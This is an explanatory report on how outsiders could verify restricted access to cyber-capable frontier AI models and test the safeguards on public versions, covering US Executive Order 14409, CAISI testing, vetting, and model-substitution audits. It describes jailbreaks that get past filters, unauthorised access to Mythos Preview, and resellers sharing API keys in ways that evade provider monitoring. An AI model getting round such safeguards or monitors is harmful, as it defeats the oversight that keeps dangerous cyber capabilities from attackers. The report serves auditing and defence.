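# Verifying government-coordinated access to restricted AI models and testing the safeguards on public ones

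## What is being restricted and what there is to verify

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. In 2026 two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, began offering some of their frontier models in two forms. The public form is open to any customer and has strong protections against misuse. The restricted form lacks some of those protections and is available only to customers the company has vetted, in some cases together with the US government. People outside these companies have to trust that only the right users reach the restricted form and that the protections on the public form work.

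### How providers serve and protect a model

These companies' models run on computers that the company or a cloud provider controls, and customers never receive a copy. Customers send text to the model over the internet, through a chat website, a coding tool or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). Every request therefore passes through systems that the provider can change at any time. The provider can look up the account, filter the request, send it to a different model or record it. The developer loses most of these options with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download.

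A safeguard is any measure that keeps people from misusing a model. Anthropic, describing the protections around its public model Claude Fable 5, names four layers:

- Access controls. The provider checks who holds an account and what that account may do.
- Safety classifiers, or filters. These are separate, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those they judge harmful.
- Safety training. The developer trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, such as a request to steal passwords.
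- Offline monitoring. Stored traffic goes through a later analysis for patterns of misuse. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly because some attacks spread over many requests.

None of these layers is a perfect defence alone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and the company relies on the combination. Filters let some harmful requests through, and users can sometimes trick them with unusual prompts. This is one form of jailbreak, or bypass, which is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Filters also block some harmless requests (false positives). A provider can let fewer harmful requests through by accepting more false positives. Anthropic does this by deliberately blocking a band of probably harmless requests, its "safety margin", which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

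### Why cybersecurity came first

Security work is hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer about to repair the code or an attacker looking for a way in. Anthropic makes the same point about penetration testing, in which security firms are hired to break into systems. The legitimate work differs from the crime in who does it and under what authorisation. Anthropic planned to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors. A filter has only the text of a request to work with, so the companies vetted users to get the information that the text lacks.

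OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. Users who passed identity and trustworthiness checks would face fewer obstacles in security work, while refusal training and automated monitors stayed in place for the general public.

Anthropic went further two months later and withheld a whole model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn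 an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Anthropic gave the model to defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, which included eleven launch partners, among them Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By 2 June the early partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members.

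Some specialists doubted that the capability was as exclusive as the launch suggested. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed eight much smaller models detecting a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. A result for one flaw is weak evidence about the thousands of others, but it matters because a restriction cannot withhold an ability that small public models already have.

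The newest models have since moved well ahead of those from the summer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes a trial in the hardest cyber range of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's AI testing body. A cyber range is a practice network built for attacks, here a well-defended corporate one. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI began releasing in June, failed all of them.

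### One model, two versions

Mythos Preview had no public counterpart until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, at the same price. The two products use the same underlying model but have different safeguards around it. When Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities by harvesting its answers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. In the early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and Anthropic says Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions.

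"Reduced-safeguard version" is a more accurate term for Mythos than "the unrestricted model", as people often call it, and there can be several such versions at once. Glasswing members received the model with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned a different version for biologists, without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters still on. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits even current approved security users from using the model for extortion or denial-of-service attacks. Anyone checking such a version first has to ask which safeguards are off, and for whom.

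OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In April 2026 it was already offering a widely available model with strong safeguards and a more permissive one, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted defenders, which Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* called a dual-track approach. On 12 May it unveiled Daybreak, a wider set of security products that builds on Trusted Access for Cyber (Turner, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). OpenAI now describes Trusted Access as "the governance model" for Daybreak, meaning the rules on who gets access to what. Approved users receive either a general model that refuses less or a model that OpenAI trained specially for security work. The specially trained model is harder to compare with the public product, since it may have skills that the public model would lack even without any filters.

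Both companies released new models in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two versions, as in June. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest specialised model on 5 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its current general models, is dated 17 November.

| Company | Open to all customers | For approved customers | Route to approval |
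|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 (same underlying model) | Cyber or Life Sciences Verification Program |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with standard safeguards | The same two models with reduced refusals | Daybreak Red |
| OpenAI | No public version | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red plus a separate approval |

Access to restricted models is open to a much wider group than it was in April. Since 6 October, Anthropic has run three tiers of cyber access, all of which include Mythos. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. The highest tier is for teams that test systems such as power grids, and each team can have up to 25 approved users. Anthropic moved the Glasswing members to this tier.

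The public filters have also changed. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A test result from June therefore describes the June filters, and testers have to repeat the test before using it to draw conclusions about Fable 5.2.

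### The access claim and the safeguard claim

The access claim is that only approved users reach the reduced-safeguard version, and that they use it for approved purposes. It can fail if someone steals an account, a company approves an applicant who lied, or an approved user does work for an outsider who would not have been approved. It appears to have failed on the first day of Glasswing, when a few members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without authorisation, according to The Next Web. A provider may also lack the means to enforce a rule. When US export controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

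The safeguard claim is that the public version does not give everyone else the same capability. Anthropic considers it likely impossible to rule out every universal bypass (one that works across a whole class of harmful requests), and aims to make any that remain so slow and costly that it can catch them before they are widely used. It also calls breaking its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The claim covers only some security tasks. Fable 5's filters are meant to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and to leave much of the rest alone. If a rival's public model becomes able to find the same flaws, Fable's ability to find them gives an attacker nothing new.

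The claims depend on each other because both versions contain the same abilities, so an attacker needs only one way in. To use invented figures, if an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the public filters and, independently, a 20% chance of getting into an approved account, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.99 × 0.80), or 20.8%. Perfect filters would lower it only to 20%. Likewise, a strict list of approved users protects very little if a universal bypass of the public version is circulating online.

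The filters on the public model and the access limits on the restricted one also work against each other in practice. Strict filters block legitimate security work, so people who need to do that work apply for the restricted model. At the June launch, Anthropic manager Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate work might be routed away from Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) adds that organisations had by then spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. Each new approval creates another account that could be stolen. Loosening the filters reduces the demand for restricted access, but it also reduces the public model's safety margin.

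### What it means to verify a claim

Verifying a claim here means obtaining evidence that would look different if the claim were false, and having someone other than the claimant examine it. Anthropic applies a similar standard to its applicants. It asks them for links to public registries and certification directories that it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

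An outsider should weigh a piece of evidence by how likely it is if the claim is true, divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose testers search for a universal bypass of the filters and find none. If no bypass exists, that result is certain. If one exists and the testers had a 30% chance of finding it, they would still find none 70% of the time. The ratio is 1 ÷ 0.7, so the odds that no universal bypass exists rise by a factor of only about 1.4. If the testers had a 95% chance of finding an existing bypass, the factor would be 20. Testers would report "no universal bypass found" in both cases, so a reader also needs to know how likely the search was to find a bypass if one existed.

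The evidence that Anthropic published with Fable 5 varies in quality by this measure. In one set of tests the filters stopped the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters. The result is evidence about plain requests but almost no evidence about evasion, because filters that were easy to evade could have produced the same result. A bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours. This is better evidence because the participants were trying to get past the filters. However, the UK AISI made progress towards a universal bypass within a brief testing window. Although that is not the same as finding one, it suggests that the bounty was a weaker search than its hours imply.

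The other half of the definition concerns who does the testing and who reports the results. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had tested its old and new filters and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders did that testing, but Anthropic reported their verdict there in its own words and did not describe what they had tried.

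For the access claim, who counts as an outsider is somewhat unclear. Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government, and under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 officials also have a part in early access to some new models. Where officials help choose the users, the government's approval cannot serve as an independent check, because the government is vouching for the list along with the company.

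## How governments arrange access to restricted models

US officials now help decide who gets early access to some American AI models. The public rules for this are about two pages long and appear in Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). President Donald Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Agencies then wrote a more detailed framework, which the White House has kept secret, so outsiders have to piece together how access works in practice from company statements, press reports and a few government documents.

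### Executive Order 14409 step by step

Trump gave three departments 60 days to set up the arrangement: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult several others, including the Commerce Department. The steps are:

1. Benchmark. The agencies develop a classified way to measure the cyber capabilities of AI models, and set a threshold. They can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
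2. Designation. The Director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold and so becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA. A developer can ask about a model that is still under development.
3. Government access. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Officials have to meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and use.
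4. Selection of partners. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get the model early. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

Developers take part voluntarily. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The 30 days of government access run up to a model's release to trusted partners, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. If a company plans to give its trusted partners a model on 31 October, the government's access under this provision could begin on 1 October. The public release might follow in November, the next spring or never, because the order sets no date for it. News coverage often leaves out the trusted-partner stage and treats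 the 30 days as a review before public release. Fortune (2026), for example, described government access "for up to 30 days before broader release", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* summarised the order as asking companies for previews before models go to the public.

The period after the 30 days matters for the access claim because that is when the model reaches organisations outside the government. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long early access may last. It is also unclear whether the government's own access ends after 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* concludes that officials and a developer could in principle restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

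An organisation left off the list has little recourse under the order, because Section 5 rules out any enforceable right against the government. Outsiders are therefore less likely to learn from a lawsuit how officials chose which organisations to include.

Section 3 also does not require testing of safeguards. The NSA's decision depends on how capable a model is at cyber tasks, so a designation is evidence that officials consider the model powerful, but not that the filters on a public version work. It is also unclear how the threshold applies to a model like the one behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which could score very differently with its cyber filters on than with them off.

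The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. An outsider could notice that a developer had stayed away, but checking whether the criteria are too narrow is much harder while the benchmark and the threshold are classified.

### Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 in June and July

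The government was controlling access to particular models before the framework existed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off. On 26 June, a government letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

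OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, to about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected that the government would have to approve each customer. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

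Accounts differ on what the government did with the list of customers:

- OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".
- Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants.
- In a memo to employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

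Officials could refuse a customer if they had to approve each one, but they may have had no say if OpenAI only shared the customers' names with them. Altman's memo is the stronger evidence because he was explaining the arrangement to his own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's control. A record of officials rejecting a company that OpenAI proposed would confirm that they could refuse customers.

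These customers did not receive a version with reduced safeguards. OpenAI warned them that its safeguards might block or delay some requests, including legitimate ones, and wanted to use the preview to learn how often this happened. Early access and reduced safeguards are therefore separate permissions, and a single list of "approved users" would not show an auditor which of them an organisation has.

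Customers could reach the preview through several routes, including Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service through which businesses use AI models. For those who used Bedrock, an auditor would probably need Amazon's records as well as OpenAI's.

The restriction lasted 13 days. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the public release, which followed on 9 July. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". Readers would need to know what the changes were, and whether CAISI retested the model afterwards, before treating the release as evidence of stronger safeguards.

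### The August framework and the trusted-partner list

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. Three days later, the White House went through it at a staff-level meeting with companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Semafor reported that AI firms, including those three and Meta, had not seen the details beforehand. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

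The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and the threshold is classified too. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House does not plan to publish it. When Axios raised this for *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official replied that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Companies outside the process may therefore have to decide whether to volunteer for the framework without having read it.

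Some of the content has leaked. Sources told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though they said "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. The order's own definition depends only on cyber capability. A cheap model that is unusually good at hacking but mediocre at everything else would therefore be covered under the order, but might not be under the leaked definition.

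The framework also leaves out open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exclusion makes some sense, because a list of approved users cannot control a model that anyone can download. But it means the framework does not cover an open-weight model even if that model can do the same things as a restricted one.

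The list of trusted partners is secret too, and most companies don't know the criteria for joining. Soon after Trump signed the order, the law firm A&O Shearman pointed out that the order contained no criteria and advised companies to approach the relevant agencies "proactively". By September places on the list were in high demand, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread confusion about how to join.

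OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the government's review before its release that month. Altman confirmed the review to Axios and said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it." OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The early-access period was therefore meant to be short, but OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. It is not clear whether the Daybreak organisations counted as trusted partners under the order or whether OpenAI chose them under its own rules.

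The White House had still not released the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may see it.

A separate agreement did become public in the autumn. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which focuses on independent audits and internal controls. On 3 December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for the agreement's four main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes a report by Semafor.

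The commitment is not legally binding, and it is uncertain whether the auditors will look at who has access to restricted models. If they do, they could compare a company's list of approved users with its user accounts. To judge whether the government had chosen suitable partners, they would also need officials to show them the criteria.

The task force has a different membership from the group that Trump put in charge of the framework. CISA has a leading role under Section 3 and regularly works with critical infrastructure operators, but it was not on the task force in October, as Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

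### What CAISI receives for testing

CAISI's testing agreements with developers are separate from the executive order, and the first ones predate it. MeriTalk reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date to August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the September commitment, were not among the five.

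The agreements provide for testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. Assessment after release is valuable because a company can change its filters at any time. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can thoroughly examine capabilities and risks related to national security. NIST, the standards institute that CAISI belongs to, did not specify which developers do this or which safeguards they remove.

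The version that testers use determines what their result means. If CAISI gave an unfiltered model 100 attack tasks and it completed 60, officials would learn roughly what an approved user could do with the restricted version and what an attacker might gain by getting past the filters on the public one, but not how hard getting past them would be. If the public version, with its filters on, completed three of the same tasks, officials would know that the filters stop most plain requests, but testers would still have to find out whether someone trying to evade the filters could raise the number towards 60. A report that gives only one of these figures, without naming the version, is easy to misread.

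A complete list of people with access to a restricted model has to include the officials who test it without its safeguards. Staff from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluators in these tests, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service makes the related point that the executive order could concentrate sensitive details about models in federal systems and make those systems a target for attackers.

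How this testing fits with the order is only partly known. The order gives the NSA the main role, since its director designates the covered models, while the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies to consult. However, CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in July, and Semafor reported that the August framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. CAISI may therefore still do much of the practical work.

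The government and the companies mostly keep the test results private. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The public can learn that CAISI tested a model and that the company then released it, but that is weak evidence about the safeguards. CAISI might have found them strong, found weaknesses that the company fixed, or found weaknesses that everyone involved decided to accept.

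### Access for allied governments

OpenAI has made its own arrangements with allied governments. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (8 July 2026), it announced that over the past month it had set up partnerships under Trusted Access for Cyber with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands. It has also set up partnerships with EU institutions such as ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. OpenAI separately described its relationship with the UK government, which covers cyber work, testing and evaluation. Some allied partners in public health and biodefence can use another OpenAI model, GPT-Rosalind.

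OpenAI did not specify there which ministries or agencies would use the models, how many people would have accounts, or which safeguards it would reduce for them. A verifier would need these details to check each partnership with a country. "Germany has access" could describe five analysts in one agency or several thousand civil servants, and the risk of a stolen account differs greatly between the two.

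The partnerships date from roughly the same weeks as the export controls on Anthropic's models. On 26 June, the government partly lifted its block on Mythos 5, allowing access for US institutions. An ally's access to advanced American models that month therefore depended heavily on which company it dealt with.

How far allies can rely on such arrangements in future is uncertain. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Two months later, Conner was still asking whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them. If it does, a foreign government's agreement with OpenAI may not be enough to get it the newest model. If the framework allows sharing with American approval, anyone checking the list of foreign users would also need the approval records.

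### Who chooses the users and who holds the model

These arrangements differ in who makes the decisions, and so in where the evidence would be.

| Form | Example | Where the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the users | Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Company records |
| The government approves the company's users | The GPT-5.6 preview in June 2026 | Company and government records |
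| The government holds a model and shares access itself | Nearest provision: Section 2(c)(iii) of Executive Order 14409 | Mainly government records |

Company-chosen access is the simplest to check, because an auditor would only compare the list of approved users with the accounts that can reach the model. Government approval adds another comparison. Suppose a company proposes 25 customers, officials approve 20 and the company switches on 21 accounts. Each list might look complete on its own, so an auditor would need both lists and the account records to see that one customer should not have access.

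A programme can mix the two forms. Anthropic, for example, involves the US government only in applications for its highest tier of cyber access, so an auditor would have to request government records for only some users.

In each of the 2026 releases above, the company or a cloud provider working with it served the model to users, and no government held the model and gave out access itself. CAISI's testing comes closest to that arrangement, since a developer gives the government a model and evaluators from several agencies may then work on it. However, this access is for testing, and NIST does not describe CAISI passing a model on to organisations outside the government.

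In Section 2(c)(iii) of the order, Trump told Homeland Security to "facilitate access" to cybersecurity tools for government bodies at every level and for organisations that run critical infrastructure, including community banks, utilities and rural hospitals. The tools can include covered frontier models "where appropriate". The wording would allow officials to run a model on government systems and give each hospital an account, or just to help each hospital get an account with the developer.

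NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June, leaves a similar choice open. In the memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to agency staff.

The difference would matter to an auditor. If the government ran the model, the developer might see only one customer, and the real users' names would be in government files that could be classified. The developer's monitoring for misuse might also stop working, because it depends on seeing the requests.

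### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The White House says that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. After reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "no such permission is required or granted," citing the clause in the order that rules out mandatory licensing. The official added that any testing or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

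Critics reply that the clause does not describe what happened. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), posted on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argues that the order had in practice set up an involuntary approval system. It cites as evidence that Fable 5 had already gone offline and that GPT-5.6 was now limited to a few US companies.

Conner argues at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In his account, the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks later OpenAI, having seen what happened to its rival, accepted a limited preview instead of the open launch it had planned. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been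 legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to the lack of public rules, disclosure and court review. He points out that, with a secret list, officials could give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's, and nobody outside would know.

Just Security puts less weight on threats and more on what the companies gain. A mandatory system without a basis in statute would probably fail in court, so the government needs the companies to cooperate. The largest developers gain by cooperating because they help write the rules and can become gatekeepers for the newest models, while smaller competitors struggle to catch up. On this view, even if a company joins willingly, the arrangement could still restrict the market much as a licence would.

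OpenAI's statements support parts of both accounts. It called the limited preview a short-term step and the strongest path to a wide release within weeks, which suggests a calculated decision. It also objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The preview is good evidence that the government can get a developer to change its launch plans by asking, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had refused.

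The same problem applies to Altman's remark about the Astra review. A company would probably agree to a review whether it valued the testing or feared export controls, so its agreement does little to show which was the reason. If a developer turned down a request and then released its model without penalty, that would be far better evidence that the process is voluntary.

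## Checking who has access and which model they use

The access claim can fail in several separate ways. A company could vet every organisation carefully and still not know who is using the model, or it could approve the right people and connect them to the wrong version. An auditor can therefore split the claim into five statements and look for evidence on each.

| Statement | Main evidence | Who holds it |
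|---|---|---|
| Each approved organisation meets the stated criteria | Applications, supporting documents, reasons for approval | The company, and the government where officials take part |
| Each user is who they say they are | Identity documents, login records | The company or the user's employer |
| The model served is the stated version with the stated safeguards | Server settings, test results, signed evidence from the hardware | The company and its cloud providers |
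| Use stays within the approved purpose | Stored requests and answers, contracts with clients | The company (requests) and the customer (contracts) |
| Nobody else has access | A full list of the people and systems that can reach the model | The company, cloud providers, contractors and government testers |

The company making the claim, or one of its partners, holds nearly all of this evidence, so the value of an audit depends on how much the auditors have to rely on what the company chooses to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and describes the lowest as the peak of current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

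### Whether organisations meet the criteria

To check an approved organisation, an auditor needs its name, the approval criteria and the documents it submitted. Outsiders may not even have the name. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, about 200 groups had access to Mythos. The company declined to name the new groups but said they came from 15 countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Outsiders have neither the names of the US government's trusted partners nor the criteria for approving them.

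An auditor with access to the records can repeat the vetting. For example, the auditor could look up the organisation's registration, then call it on a publicly listed number to ask whether the applicant works there. A front company might still pass, because registration proves that a company exists but not what it does. An honest organisation can also change after approval, for example under a new owner.

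Auditors could test the vetting process by submitting fictitious applications, with the agreement of a few senior people at the company. If reviewers approved three out of 20, an impostor who applied five times under different names would have about a 56% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.85⁵). Reading the approved files might not reveal this weakness, because reviewers would have filed the successful fakes as genuine.

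### Whether users are who they say they are

When someone enrols in an online service that checks identity, they usually show a photo ID, and the provider may compare it with a live picture of their face. At each later login, the system normally checks only a password, a code or a physical security key, so the person logging in may not be the one who enrolled.

Software usually connects to a model with an API key, a long secret string that gives the same access to anyone who copies it. Unofficial resellers depend on this. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services, which they call "shadow APIs". They resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them. The resellers connect with their own credentials, so thousands of users may look like one customer to the developer. Eleven of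 the services ran on open-source software with tools for managing keys and redistributing access.

That study covers ordinary commercial models, so it is not evidence that anyone resells Mythos. But an approved firm could share restricted access in the same way, and the provider's files on that firm would still be accurate. An auditor could look for warning signs, such as one API key being used from several countries or at all hours, but a careful reseller could avoid these by sending all its customers' requests through one office computer. Physical security keys make sharing harder, but an approved user can still type in someone else's question and pass on the answer.

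### The nationality problem in June 2026

The export controls of 12 June required Anthropic to check whether its users were foreign nationals, which it had never needed to know before. The government's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign nationals in real time, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers.

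The information that online companies usually have about their customers is a poor guide to nationality:

- An internet address gives a rough location, which the user can disguise. A French citizen in Boston and an American in Paris would both end up in the wrong group.
- A payment card shows where someone banks.
- An ordinary US driving licence confirms a name and a face but does not establish citizenship.
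- A business account identifies the employer. The provider may never learn the names of the staff, and if the employer builds the model into its own product, the provider may know nothing about that product's users.

A passport is much better evidence. Many passports have a chip with data signed by the issuing country, and a phone can read the chip and check the signature. However, the provider has to collect this evidence before an order arrives. That would be manageable for a team of 25 approved users, but Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A passport also does not show whether its holder has a second nationality, or who uses the account after enrolment.

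In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for evaluating users' nationality. An auditor could check the list of US institutions that the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June far more easily than every user's nationality, but the list does not identify the individuals who use the model at those institutions.

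Outsiders could see this failure only because Anthropic admitted it could not make the check and closed the service. A provider could instead have blocked foreign internet addresses, kept the models running and announced that it had complied. Outsiders would then have struggled to tell that many foreign nationals still had access.

### Statistical tests of which model is answering

Customers of a closed model see only its answers, so the provider could be using a cheaper model, a compressed copy or different hidden instructions without their knowing. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that some approved security researchers did not understand what type of access AI companies had given them.

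Asking a model for its name is not a reliable test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues gave several models a hidden instruction to say they were Llama, a model made by Meta, and the models mostly did so. Statistical tests use the wording of the answers instead, because models tend to choose different words. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (the addresses where software sends requests) run by three shadow APIs this way, and 11 of the endpoints failed. The researchers warn that a match with another model's style supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it.

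A provider could also substitute a different model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for this, which works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a few hundred ordinary requests to the endpoint.
2. The auditor runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each answer is for that model. An answer full of words to which the model gives a low probability is very surprising.
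3. The auditor adjusts for the provider's settings. Providers can make a model's word choices more or less random, which shifts the scores of all the answers together.
4. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations more surprising than expected. If there are too many, the endpoint fails. In one setting the limit was five answers out of 200.

The researchers used real answers from two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, and six possible substitutes. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of audits. The requests for one audit cost less than 16 cents.

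Close relatives of the claimed model were much harder to detect. In the worst setting, the substitute was the previous release of Qwen, running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers. The test detected the substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of 400 requests. In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged a provider that disclosed that it added its own hidden instructions, so an auditor has to investigate why a provider failed before accusing anyone.

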